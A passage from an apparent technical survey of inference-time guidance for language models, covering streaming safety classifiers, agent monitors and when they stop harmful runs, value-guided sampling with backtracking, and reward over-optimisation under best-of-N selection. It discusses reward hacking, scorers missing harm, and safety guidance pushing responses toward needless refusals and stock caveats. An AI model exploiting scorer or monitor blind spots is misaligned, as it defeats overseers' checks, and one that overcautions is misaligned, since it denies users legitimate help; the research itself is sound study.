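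Neither method limits unnecessary interventions the way value-filtered decoding does. Steering 20% of the tokens in a 200-token response gives the system 40 chances to change it, so most responses could change even though the system leaves most tokens alone.

### Stopping the response

The bluntest option is to stop the response. A streaming classifier reads the text as the base model writes it and cuts it off when the predicted harm crosses a threshold. This works even when the base model has no good candidate for the next token, because the classifier doesn't have to find a better continuation. But a false alarm is worse for the user than when a filter wrongly rejects a single token, because the user loses the rest of the response, whereas with a filter they may still get a different but equally good answer.

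Such classifiers must therefore raise very few false alarms on real traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for prompts and another that reads the response as the model generates it, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The system increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and inference compute by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the successor system had a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic.

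The successor screens all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. A false alarm at the first stage therefore adds some computation but does not block the answer. Anthropic reports that the full system uses 40 times less compute than its baseline, in which one classifier checks every exchange in context.

Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, comes in two versions. The Stream version labels each token of a response during generation, and the Gen version judges a prompt or response as a whole. Both have a "controversial" category between safe and unsafe. Operators can choose whether to block that category, depending on how many unnecessary refusals they will accept.

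### Stopping in time

Detecting harmful text is of little use once the user has read it. Timing matters even more for agents, which can send an email or delete a file before anyone reads the output. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 monitors on about 4,000 recorded agent runs. For each unsafe run, GPT-5.6 marked the last step at which stopping would still have prevented the harm.

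Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 43.7% of the unsafe runs, but only 24.4% in time. The Gen version wasn't built to follow a response token by token, and such a large gap was unusual. For 12 of the 14 monitors, late alarms accounted for at most 2.3 percentage points. Missing the harm entirely and interrupting safe runs were more common problems.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never interrupted |
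|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 75.6% | 48.7% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

ShieldAgent missed very little harm, but it interrupted nearly two thirds of the safe runs. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones, probably because it judges whether text is harmful, and a dangerous tool call can look ordinary. Even Claude Sonnet 5 interrupted more than one safe run in ten. Real traffic contains fewer borderline cases than these benchmarks, but a monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong: a false alarm rate of 2% per step would interrupt 18% of ten-step runs. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had an advantage, since a related model marked the deadlines.

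StepSafe, the monitor that Gu and colleagues trained, can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. Its training reward depends on timing. Before any sign of risk, only continuing earns a reward. Once a risk is visible but the agent has not yet broken a rule, asking earns more than stopping. At the last step where the harm can still be prevented, only stopping earns a reward. The monitor therefore shouldn't stop an agent just for opening a file of personal data if the agent has permission to put that data in a report.

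The monitor also had to learn when not to intervene. Extra training on explanations of real violations reduced the share of uninterrupted safe runs from 79.1% to 77.1%. When Gu and colleagues added rules drawn from the monitor's false alarms, the share rose to 80.0%. They then tested it on 327 pairs of runs, each pair containing a safe and an unsafe run of the same task. The 4-billion-parameter version classified both runs correctly in 75.5% of pairs. Before training, it did so in 36.4% of pairs and flagged both runs in 55%.

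## How small scoring errors grow over a long text

A value model's errors can add up over the tokens of a response. With exact values, a system can sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues show that slightly wrong values can break this procedure, and they propose a remedy, VGB, that lets the system erase text as well as write it.

### A 5% error, repeated

In the earlier example of random strings of the letters a, b and c, where only strings without a c are acceptable, a system with exact values writes a and b with equal probability. Suppose instead that the value model is exact except that it overvalues by 5% every prefix that ends in a. At each step, a then has a weight of 1.05 and b a weight of 1, so the system writes a with probability 1.05/2.05, or 51.2%.

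Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

| Length in tokens | Average number of a's, exact values | Average number of a's, with the error | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
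|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 51.2 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 200 | 204.9 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,122 | 50 | 0.78 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length, but the random variation that hides it grows only with the square root of the length. At 10,000 tokens, a string has more than 5,061 a's about 11% of the time when the values are exact and 89% of the time when they contain the error.

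The value model is never more than 5% wrong about any prefix, but the system applies the 5% bonus every time it writes an a. A string with 60 a's and 40 b's therefore becomes 1.05^20 ≈ 2.65 times as likely as one with 40 a's and 60 b's, although the two should be equally likely. Always choosing the option with the higher value would be worse, because the system would write only a's.

Every string in this example is still acceptable, so the error only reduces variety. In real text, a safety model that slightly overvalued cautious phrases might similarly fill a response with warnings, none of which would look wrong on its own.

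### A scorer that is one step late

Timing errors can also lower the reward. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes random 0s and 1s, and the reward is the share of 1s. They set the strength of the tilt so that exact guidance would produce a 1 about 73% of the time.

The value model scores each prefix with the correct value for the text one digit earlier. Its scores are always within a factor of two of the truth. But when the system compares 0 and 1 as the next digit, both get the same score because they share all the earlier text, so the system picks each half the time, as it would without guidance.

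The late score is still useful because it shows whether the previous digit was a good choice, though it can't help choose the current one. A system that only moves forward can't use this information, because it has already committed to the previous digit.

### Writing and erasing

VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking) treats all possible prefixes as a tree. The empty response is the root, each added token leads to a new branch, and complete responses are the leaves. The system takes a random walk on this tree:

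1. It starts with an empty response.
2. It gives each possible next token the weight p(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token), as in ordinary guidance.
3. It gives the option of erasing the last token the weight V(prefix).
4. It picks one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4. In the experiments, it stops at the first complete response.

Suppose that in the warfarin example, the value model wrongly gives "the easiest way is" a value of 0.5 instead of 0.1. For simplicity, each phrase counts as one token. A forward-only system gives this phrase a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and "please don't do this" a weight of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so it starts the harmful explanation 43% of the time instead of 13%. If the value model is right about the next token, the weights of all the continuations add up to 0.1, while the weight for erasing is 0.5. VGB then erases the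 phrase with a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 83%.

VGB also uses the late scorer. In the middle of a string, it erases a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time.

### Why erasing cancels the errors

In VGB, overvaluing a prefix makes the system more likely to enter it, but also more likely to leave it by erasing. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between a prefix and its extension equally often in both directions. The frequency is proportional to

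p(longer prefix) · V(longer prefix)

With forward-only guidance, the probability of a string includes a factor of 1.05 for every "a" in it. VGB's relative probability of visiting a complete response includes only one value, the response's own, because a complete response has no continuations and links only to the prefix before it. If the system knows the true reward of complete responses, the walk therefore visits each one in proportion to its probability under the tilted distribution, even if the values at earlier prefixes are wrong.

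Erasing tokens makes VGB slower. With exact values, the weights of all the continuations add up to the value of the current prefix, which is also the weight for erasing the last token. VGB therefore erases half the time even when nothing is wrong, and it needs about H² moves to complete a response of H tokens, or 10,000 moves for 100 tokens.

The idea comes from theoretical computer science. In 1989, Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum used such a walk to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into almost perfectly random samples of them. VGB extends the method to base models that give some texts higher probability than others.

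### What the proofs assume

The stronger of two guarantees for VGB assumes that every value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and that the exact reward of complete responses is known. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distribution of complete responses then comes as close as desired to the tilted distribution. The walk runs for a fixed number of moves, which grows with H² · (1 + ε)⁴ if logarithmic factors are ignored, and starts again if it ends on an incomplete response. These restarts bring the total number of moves to about H³. The experiments instead stop at the first complete response, which the proof doesn't cover.

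The other guarantee requires the values to be accurate only on average, and it doesn't need the exact final reward. It limits how rare VGB can make most good responses, but the limit is loose. With 100 tokens, an average error of 5% and an allowance for missing 10% of the tilted distribution, a response could still be about 53,000 times less likely than it should be. The shortfall can be far larger with forward-only guidance, because it can grow exponentially with length.

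Even the weaker assumption is strict, because it concerns the ratio between estimated and true values, averaged over text from the tilted distribution. Value models usually learn by minimising the squared error on the base model's own text. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which a value model does well by such measures but gives no useful guidance on the good responses. An error of 0.05 is small for a prefix worth 0.9, but it is 50 times the value of a prefix worth 0.001. The guarantees are therefore probably most relevant when the base model already succeeds often, as on many safety prompts, and least relevant to very hard problems.

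### Brackets, test cases and a missing letter

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks where they could check the results. In one, a small language model had to complete strings of balanced brackets. Its training text had mostly square brackets, but the test string began with 16 round ones. Without guidance, the model completed the string correctly 2.8% of the time. The table shows results from 3,000 completions per method. A step is a move in VGB and a token or candidate token in the other methods.

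| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token reweighting | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 16 candidates per 4-token block | 272 | 90.2% | 53 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB raised accuracy from 58% to 93% without reducing variety, but took 23 times as many steps as reweighting. If only correctness mattered, picking the best of eight candidates would take less computation and be slightly more accurate.

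Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. Over 12 starting strings, VGB with momentum matched the intended distribution no better than reweighting did, even though it looks like the best option in the table. Plain VGB did better than reweighting on all 12. It averaged about 416 steps, compared with 604 for redrawing whole responses until one was correct, and took fewer steps on 10 of the 12 strings. But redrawing gives exactly the right distribution, which VGB only approximated.

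In another test, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB and reweighting both used a program to check the final answer, so every test case was valid. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of list lengths from 92 to 70, a difference of about two standard errors. The methods were about equal in the types of object they used and the variety of test cases. VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the value model used only the base model's hidden state at the last token, instead of an average over all the tokens written so far.

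The last task was to write a 32-token text without the letter "e", which the model managed without guidance in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. Instead of training a value model, the researchers used a simple rule that gives zero to any prefix containing an "e" and otherwise a value that rises as the text nears its end. Forward-only guidance with this rule produced a sentence about buying "two hamburgars", presumably because the model had already started the word when it reached the forbidden letter. VGB can go back and choose another word. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's texts more coherent over a wide range of settings.

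These tasks involve at most a few dozen tokens, so they show that erasing can correct a value model's errors, but not that erasing is practical for long responses.

### What this means for long reasoning traces

The error grows with the number of choices, not the number of tokens. Value-Guided Search makes at most four choices per response because its blocks are 4,096 tokens long. With the 5% error from the letter example, the total variation distance is only about 0.02 after four choices and about 0.04 after 20 choices, roughly the number SafeWork-R1 makes in a full-length response. Making fewer choices may be another reason large blocks worked best in Value-Guided Search, although the error at each choice could be larger for a block than for a token.

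Large blocks would also reduce the compute VGB needs. At one token per move, a trace of 10,000 tokens would need on the order of 100 million moves. Dividing the trace into four blocks would reduce that to about 16 moves, though each erasure would discard thousands of tokens. Erasing a block also can't produce a good replacement if the base model almost never proposes one.

Reasoning models already do something similar when they write "Wait" and change course. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) studies this in a simplified task, finding a path through a graph. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards taught the model to back out of dead ends efficiently, while training it to imitate only the shortest solutions could make its search exponentially long. A model trained with this kind of reinforcement learning can backtrack without an external scorer, but the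 wrong turn stays in its reasoning trace.

### Beams, resampling and old prefixes

Beam search doesn't solve the problem. It can fail even with exact values, as the earlier example with 20 digits showed, and with inexact values it can permanently discard a good prefix because of one low score. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps all earlier prefixes available. It picks the best prefixes from a random part of this pool, so an underrated one sometimes gets another chance. If it picked from the whole pool, the prefixes that won the last round would still outrank the older ones. With the same number of tokens, this method was more accurate on mathematics benchmarks than strong methods guided by process reward models.

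Resampling, or sequential Monte Carlo, works on many partial responses at once. After each step, it weights each response by its new value divided by its previous value, then draws the next set in proportion to these weights. Promising responses get copied and poor ones tend to disappear. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that this can match or improve on VGB's guarantees. When the values are accurate only on average, resampling comes close to the tilted distribution, whereas VGB's proof only guarantees that good responses don't become too rare. Resampling also finishes in H rounds because the responses can grow in parallel, while VGB has to make its moves one after another.

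The guarantee is impractical, though, because it requires about 1.5 million parallel responses to ensure a distance of 0.1 in the letter example at 100 tokens. Forward-only guidance achieves that distance with one response. Golowich and colleagues also prove that any method of this kind that doesn't look ahead needs more parallel responses as texts get longer. But their formula for this minimum gives only about one response at 10,000 steps, so the limit hardly matters in practice.

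Golowich and colleagues found that resampling with 32 responses did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems in Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They then distorted the process reward model's scores by different amounts on ten of the problems. Scores that led further from the tilted distribution often gave higher accuracy, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong solutions, even if they also remove some correct ones. A user who needs one correct answer doesn't need every correct solution to keep its proper share, so the growth in total variation distance may overstate the harm in mathematics.

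Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask how consistent the scores must be from one step to the next. An exact value equals the average of the values one step later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If the mismatch between a score and this average is at most about 1/T for a response of T steps, resampling takes time that grows polynomially with T. With larger mismatches, the time can grow exponentially in the worst case. For 10,000 steps, that limit is about 0.01%. VGB handles the letter example despite mismatches of a few per cent, because they don't build up into a large error about any one prefix. Zhu and Lu also prove that a method that follows a single response forward can't be made arbitrarily accurate unless the values are perfect.

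Other recent work extends VGB or aims to improve the scores. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies the walk to models that fill in text in any order, and adds momentum to reduce back-and-forth movement. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader family of random searches that can rewind. The scorer in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) also estimates how trustworthy each score is, and the system uses this estimate to decide which uncertain prefix to continue and when to stop. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) lowers scores to correct for systematic overestimates. This correction matters most when the overestimates differ between prefixes, since a factor shared by every prefix would cancel out in VGB.

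## Selecting too hard on an imperfect score

A scorer's errors do more damage when there are more candidates to choose from, even if the system chooses only once. A candidate can win because it is good or because its score is too high, and adding candidates makes it more likely that the winner is overrated. Past a certain point, true quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking.

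### One response in a hundred

Suppose a scorer rates 99% of a base model's responses correctly, and the true quality of those responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other 1% are worthless, but the scorer gives them full marks. If any of these worthless responses appear among N candidates, one of them is selected. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N.

| Candidates | Chance that a worthless response wins | Average score | Average true quality | KL bound |
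|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.99 | 0.52 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 4.55 |

True quality peaks at 9 or 10 candidates. With 64, the selected response's average score is nearly perfect, but the user is hardly better off than with a single response. The scorer is right 99% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test, which checks typical responses, would rate it as excellent. But selection depends on the few responses with the highest scores.

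### How far selection moves the model

The last column gives the upper bound on the KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N. To derive it, rank all possible responses by score, with u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The winner of N draws ranks below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N, so the winner's rank has density N · u^(N−1). A single draw's rank has density 1. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(N · u^(N−1)) over winners, and since log u averages −1/N, this equals log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound. The true divergence can be lower because draws can coincide. For example, if the base model always wrote the same response, the divergence would be zero for any N.

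Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely. With 256 candidates, a flaw that occurs in one in a million responses would still occur in fewer than one in 3,900.

Guidance in steps weakens this protection. SafeWork-R1 chooses among four candidates about 20 times in a full-length response, so it could in principle make a response up to 4^20 (about a trillion) times as likely. The KL bound for 20 such choices is 12.7, and best-of-N would need about 900,000 candidates to have the same bound. Real runs probably stay well below these limits, but choosing among four candidates at each step may still add up to strong selection.

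Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on early language models. They used one reward model as the source of true reward and trained imperfect scorers to imitate it. Under best-of-N, the gain in true reward closely followed α√K − βK, where K is the KL divergence and α and β depend on the scorer. True reward therefore rises at first and then falls as K grows. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the responses and to make them worse. Larger base models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

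*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the position of the peak also depends on how much preference data the scorer was trained on. A KL limit that suits one scorer may therefore be too loose for another.

### Where more selection starts to hurt

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They consider methods where increasing a single setting, such as N in best-of-N, raises both the average score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if the setting has a value above which the true reward is always lower. They call the largest such value the hacking threshold, but every value past the peak meets this condition, so they must mean the smallest. In the table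 above, the threshold is N = 10.

Their main theorem states that, as the setting rises, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It makes three assumptions:

- Raising the setting shifts probability towards higher-scoring responses, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises steadily with rank.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to the setting also rises with rank. For best-of-N, this derivative is 1/N + log u.
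- The true reward is bounded and never negative.

These assumptions are too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose a response is good if its score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of getting a good response is then 40% with one candidate, 61% with 3, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so it has two turning points. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases.

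Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows for steady improvement. Under the stricter condition, over-optimisation occurs only if the true reward rises with the score at first, then falls among the highest-scoring responses. If the scorer is still accurate for those responses, adding candidates does no harm.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the example above, ordinary best-of-N with unlimited candidates would always return a worthless response. Soft best-of-N with λ = 10 would return one 9% of the time and keep true quality at about 0.82.

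Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson instead varies the number of candidates. For each prompt, it draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with the result as N. This mixture of small and large N comes very close to the tilted distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the tilted distribution's for the same average score. But the tilted distribution is based on the imperfect score, so setting μ too high still leads to over-optimisation.

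Both methods need a good setting, and HedgeTune looks for one:

1. The developer collects responses with both a score and a true reward.
2. HedgeTune converts the scores to ranks between 0 and 1.
3. It finds the setting at which a small increase would no longer change the average true reward.

For best-of-N, the last step means solving

∫ r(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward at rank u. The factor 1 + N · log u is negative below rank e^(−1/N) and positive above it. Raising N therefore takes probability from the responses below that rank and gives it to those above. At N = 10 the dividing line is the 90th percentile, and at the hacking threshold the gain and the loss cancel. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-N, where tuning is harder and ran into numerical problems.

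In their first language model experiment, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and deliberately made the score wrong. It matched the true reward except at the top, where better summaries got lower scores. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, even when this reversal affected only the top 5%.

The second experiment used scorers with natural errors. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter scorers on 10,000 to 80,000 of the reward model's preferences, with or without 25% label noise. Over-optimisation appeared even without noise, and was worse with noise or less data. In those cases, tuning found the peak in true reward. In some other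 runs, adding candidates lowered true reward from the start, so the best choice was N = 1. In others, true reward fell or stayed flat and then rose at large N, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the improvement.

The scorers were about 30 times smaller than the model they guided, so the experiment is weak evidence of how soon a modern scorer would fail. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models with separate scores for safety and the task, and softer selection also had only a modest effect there. With 75 candidates, no single selection strength was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

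Another approach is to correct the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes that reward models go wrong on responses unlike their training data, so it makes the scores more pessimistic. In its experiments, as N grew, ordinary best-of-N improved and then declined, while the adjusted version kept improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant that provably eliminates reward hacking, but warns that it may be too conservative in practice.

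### Choosing N from logged data

HedgeTune needs the true reward of every response in its sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting it from a stronger reward model or a language model judge, but then tuning protects only against errors that the stronger model or judge doesn't share.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, reduce the requirement to one observed reward per prompt, such as whether a user's task succeeded. Best-of-N makes a response at rank u (from 0 to 1) about N · u^(N−1) times as likely. With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and one at the median half as likely. Their method draws extra responses to estimate each logged response's rank, then weights its observed reward accordingly. A reward predictor reduces the noise, and the estimate stays right on average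 even if the predictor is poor.

The method computes a cautious lower bound on how much each option for N improves on a single response, adjusting for the number of options compared. It picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chosen N is at least as good as a single response with a probability that the developer sets, for example 95%.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 problems. When an older 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, the selected response's score kept rising with N, but accuracy peaked and then fell. When the same model was used to select responses from Qwen3.5-4B, a fixed N of 256 often did worse than no selection. The cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimate.

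The estimates are much less precise for large N, because best-of-256 favours responses that rarely appear in the logs. In a simulation, the 95% confidence interval was 0.05 wide at N = 8 and 0.46 wide at N = 256. The guarantee also covers only the average over prompts, so N could still be too high for some of them, such as medical questions. The method works for best-of-N on complete responses, not for value models that choose at every step.

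### What a safety model might overrate

The simplest way for a model to get a high safety score is to refuse every request. The score may measure safety accurately, but it is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Shanghai AI Lab reports that guidance steers SafeWork-R1 towards "safe or refusal-oriented responses from the initial steps".

Even a slight preference in the safety model can make stock caveats much more common. Suppose 20% of candidate blocks contain a phrase such as "always consult a professional", and the safety model scores those blocks slightly higher for it. If there are four candidates at each choice and they are otherwise about equal, a block with a caveat will be chosen whenever at least one candidate has one, which happens 59% of the time. Over 20 choices, about 12 of the chosen blocks would contain a caveat, compared with about 4 if they were picked at random.

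A model for human values could similarly overrate a pleasing tone. SafeWork-R1's value verifier rewards responses that turn a malicious request towards something constructive. It might count a few kind words about how hard it is to care for a parent as doing this, even in a response that explains the hidden dose. This is speculation, as Shanghai AI Lab reports no such test.

There is also some evidence of harm that the scorer misses. When Shanghai AI Lab reviewed some of SafeWork-R1's jailbreak conversations by hand, it found more warnings than in other models' responses, as well as harmful answers that the safety verifier had not rated as very harmful. The lab doesn't describe these conversations as guided, but SafeWork-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning with the same verifier as a source of reward. The extra warnings and underrated harm are consistent with over-optimisation, although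 the lab didn't test whether the warnings caused the low harm ratings.

Strict safety checks can fail in a related way. If a learned safety filter lets some unsafe responses through, choosing the accepted response with the highest reward can amplify the mistake, according to *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026). On the warfarin prompt, the most detailed response may be a full explanation of how to hide the tablets, and a knowledge model could well rank it first if it gets past the filter.

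### Shared blind spots

A second scorer helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two scorers each overrate 1% of responses, and the system uses the lower of their two scores. If their mistakes are independent, both overrate only one response in 10,000, and the chance that 256 candidates include such a response is 2.5%, compared with 92% for a single scorer. But if half of each scorer's mistakes are shared, both overrate one response in 200, and the chance is still 72%.

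Averaging has the same limit. If a scorer's error is the sum of a shared part with variance b² and an individual part with variance s², the average of k scorers has an error variance of b² + s²/k. Adding scorers shrinks only the second term. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement between scorers reveals only their individual errors, so they can all give an answer the same wrong score. But an error that raises the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount is harmless, because it doesn't change which response scores highest.

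*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found in early experiments that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased scorers help, but notes that models fine-tuned from the same base may share mistakes.

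Ensembles can also fail when a model is optimised hard enough against them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgement of several evaluators. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept increasing. The model had apparently found strategies that earned high scores from all the evaluators. This is a severe test of an ensemble, because training can push a model much further than choosing among a few candidates.

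SafeWork-R1's three value models each predict something different, so they are not an ensemble in this sense. The knowledge model corrects a mistake by the safety model only if the response is also poor on knowledge. The safety and value verifiers could also share blind spots with SafeWork-R1 itself, because all of them are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL models. Using a safety scorer from an unrelated model family would be a sensible precaution.

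### Grading by the training judge

A study that grades responses with the same judge that trained the guide cannot detect over-optimisation. In the table at the start of this section, such a study would report a perfect average score with 256 candidates, although true quality was 0.08.

Value-filtered decoding has this weakness because the same Llama model labelled the training data and judged the results. Einbinder and colleagues also used that model as one of their three base models. Every method they compared used the same value model, so the ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the improvement over the unguided model. They also scored the responses with a separate reward model, and the filter had the best trade-off between that score and similarity to the base model. But the reward model measures overall quality, so it can't confirm the safety gain.

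SafeWork-R1 probably has the same weakness. Verifiers graded the guided runs and are also the most likely source of the value models' rewards, since Shanghai AI Lab says it used them in both training and inference. The safety verifier was correct on 86% of cases in the lab's own test set. Guidance could exploit its errors, so part of the large rise in the safety score could come from unsafe responses that the verifier scores as safe.

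The knowledge results are more reassuring, because accuracy, as scored by fixed rules, rose while the knowledge verifier's score hardly moved. If guidance had mainly exploited the verifier, the verifier's score should have risen more than accuracy.

A better test would score the same responses with both the judge used in training and an independent judge, at several strengths of selection. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the independent judge's levels off or falls, the system is over-optimising. The independent judge could even be trained on the same data, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimising for one reward model didn't always improve the score from another trained on the same examples. Human ratings of a few hundred responses would be more convincing, especially for safety, where neither Einbinder and colleagues nor Shanghai AI Lab reports an independent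 score for their guided runs.

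## What guidance costs and how it compares with training

Unlike training, which is done once, guidance uses extra resources for every response. The base model generates more text, the system has to run the scorers and hold them in memory, and the user waits longer.

### The price of one response

If a system uses SafeWork-R1's settings and, at each step, draws four candidates of 100 tokens and keeps one, a 1,000-token response takes ten steps.

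| Part of the cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the base model writes | 10 steps × 4 candidates × 100 | 4,000 |
| Scorings | 10 steps × 4 candidates × 3 value models | 120 |
| Tokens the value models read, with a cache | 120 × 100 | 12,000 |
| Tokens the value models read, without a cache | 4 × 3 × (100 + 200 + … + 1,000) | 66,000 |

A cache stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so each value model only has to process the 100 new tokens. Without a cache, the model processes the prompt and the whole response again every time. The table doesn't count this repeated processing of the prompt.

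A model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. SafeWork-R1 has about 72 billion parameters, so an unguided 1,000-token response takes about 144 trillion operations. Writing four candidates per step multiplies that by 4. If each of the three value models had 7 billion parameters, scoring the candidates would raise the total to 5.2 times the unguided computation with a cache, or 10.4 times without one. If the value models were as large as SafeWork-R1, the total would be 16 times the unguided computation even with a cache.

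These figures depend heavily on what "100 lookahead steps" means. If the base model generated 100 tokens ahead to choose each token, it would generate 400,000 tokens for the same response.

At two bytes per parameter, three 7-billion-parameter value models take up 42 GB of memory, compared with 144 GB for SafeWork-R1. If one scorer covered every dimension, as in PARM, a 7-billion-parameter version would need 14 GB. *UniARM* (2026) also aims for a single scorer.

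Waiting time grows more slowly than computation because a GPU can generate several candidates at once. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, timed a 7-billion-parameter model that chose among sampled reasoning steps. Going from 4 candidates to 16 raised the time per step, including scoring, from 0.57 to 0.94 seconds. On a busy server, though, the extra candidates take up capacity that could serve other users' requests.

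Published timings can be hard to compare. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) measured 7.7 seconds for ARGS to write 128 tokens and 87 seconds for CARDS, but the CARDS paper had found CARDS about three times faster than ARGS. Both papers used a 7-billion-parameter Llama. Details such as caching and the acceptance threshold probably affect these timings more than the decoding rule does.

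### Smaller scorers and fewer calls

A scorer that reads the base model's hidden states doesn't have to process the text again. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) feeds the hidden states from the end of each reasoning step to a small network that ranks the candidate solutions. The network has about 2 million parameters and learns only from whether the base model's own solutions were correct. On four mathematics benchmarks, it matched or beat a text verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of base model and benchmark.

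A verifier with 55 million parameters is already tiny next to a 7-billion-parameter value model, so the comparison doesn't show that HSRM could replace a large value model. Reducing the computation used for scoring also has a limited effect on the total. In the SafeWork-R1 example with a cache, value models that required no computation would lower the total only from 5.2 to 4, because most of the computation goes into writing candidates.

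Reducing the number of verifier calls helps most when each call takes a lot of computation, as with some recent process reward models that write out a long chain of reasoning before scoring a step. In *GICA*, Amiri, V and colleagues treat the choice of what to check as a bandit problem, using the results so far to decide where the next check would be most useful and sharing information between related steps. Their method matched the accuracy of checking every step, with 4.6 times fewer verifier calls and 4.5 times less running time than competing bandit methods. The reduction compared with checking every step should be larger, since those competing methods already skip some checks.

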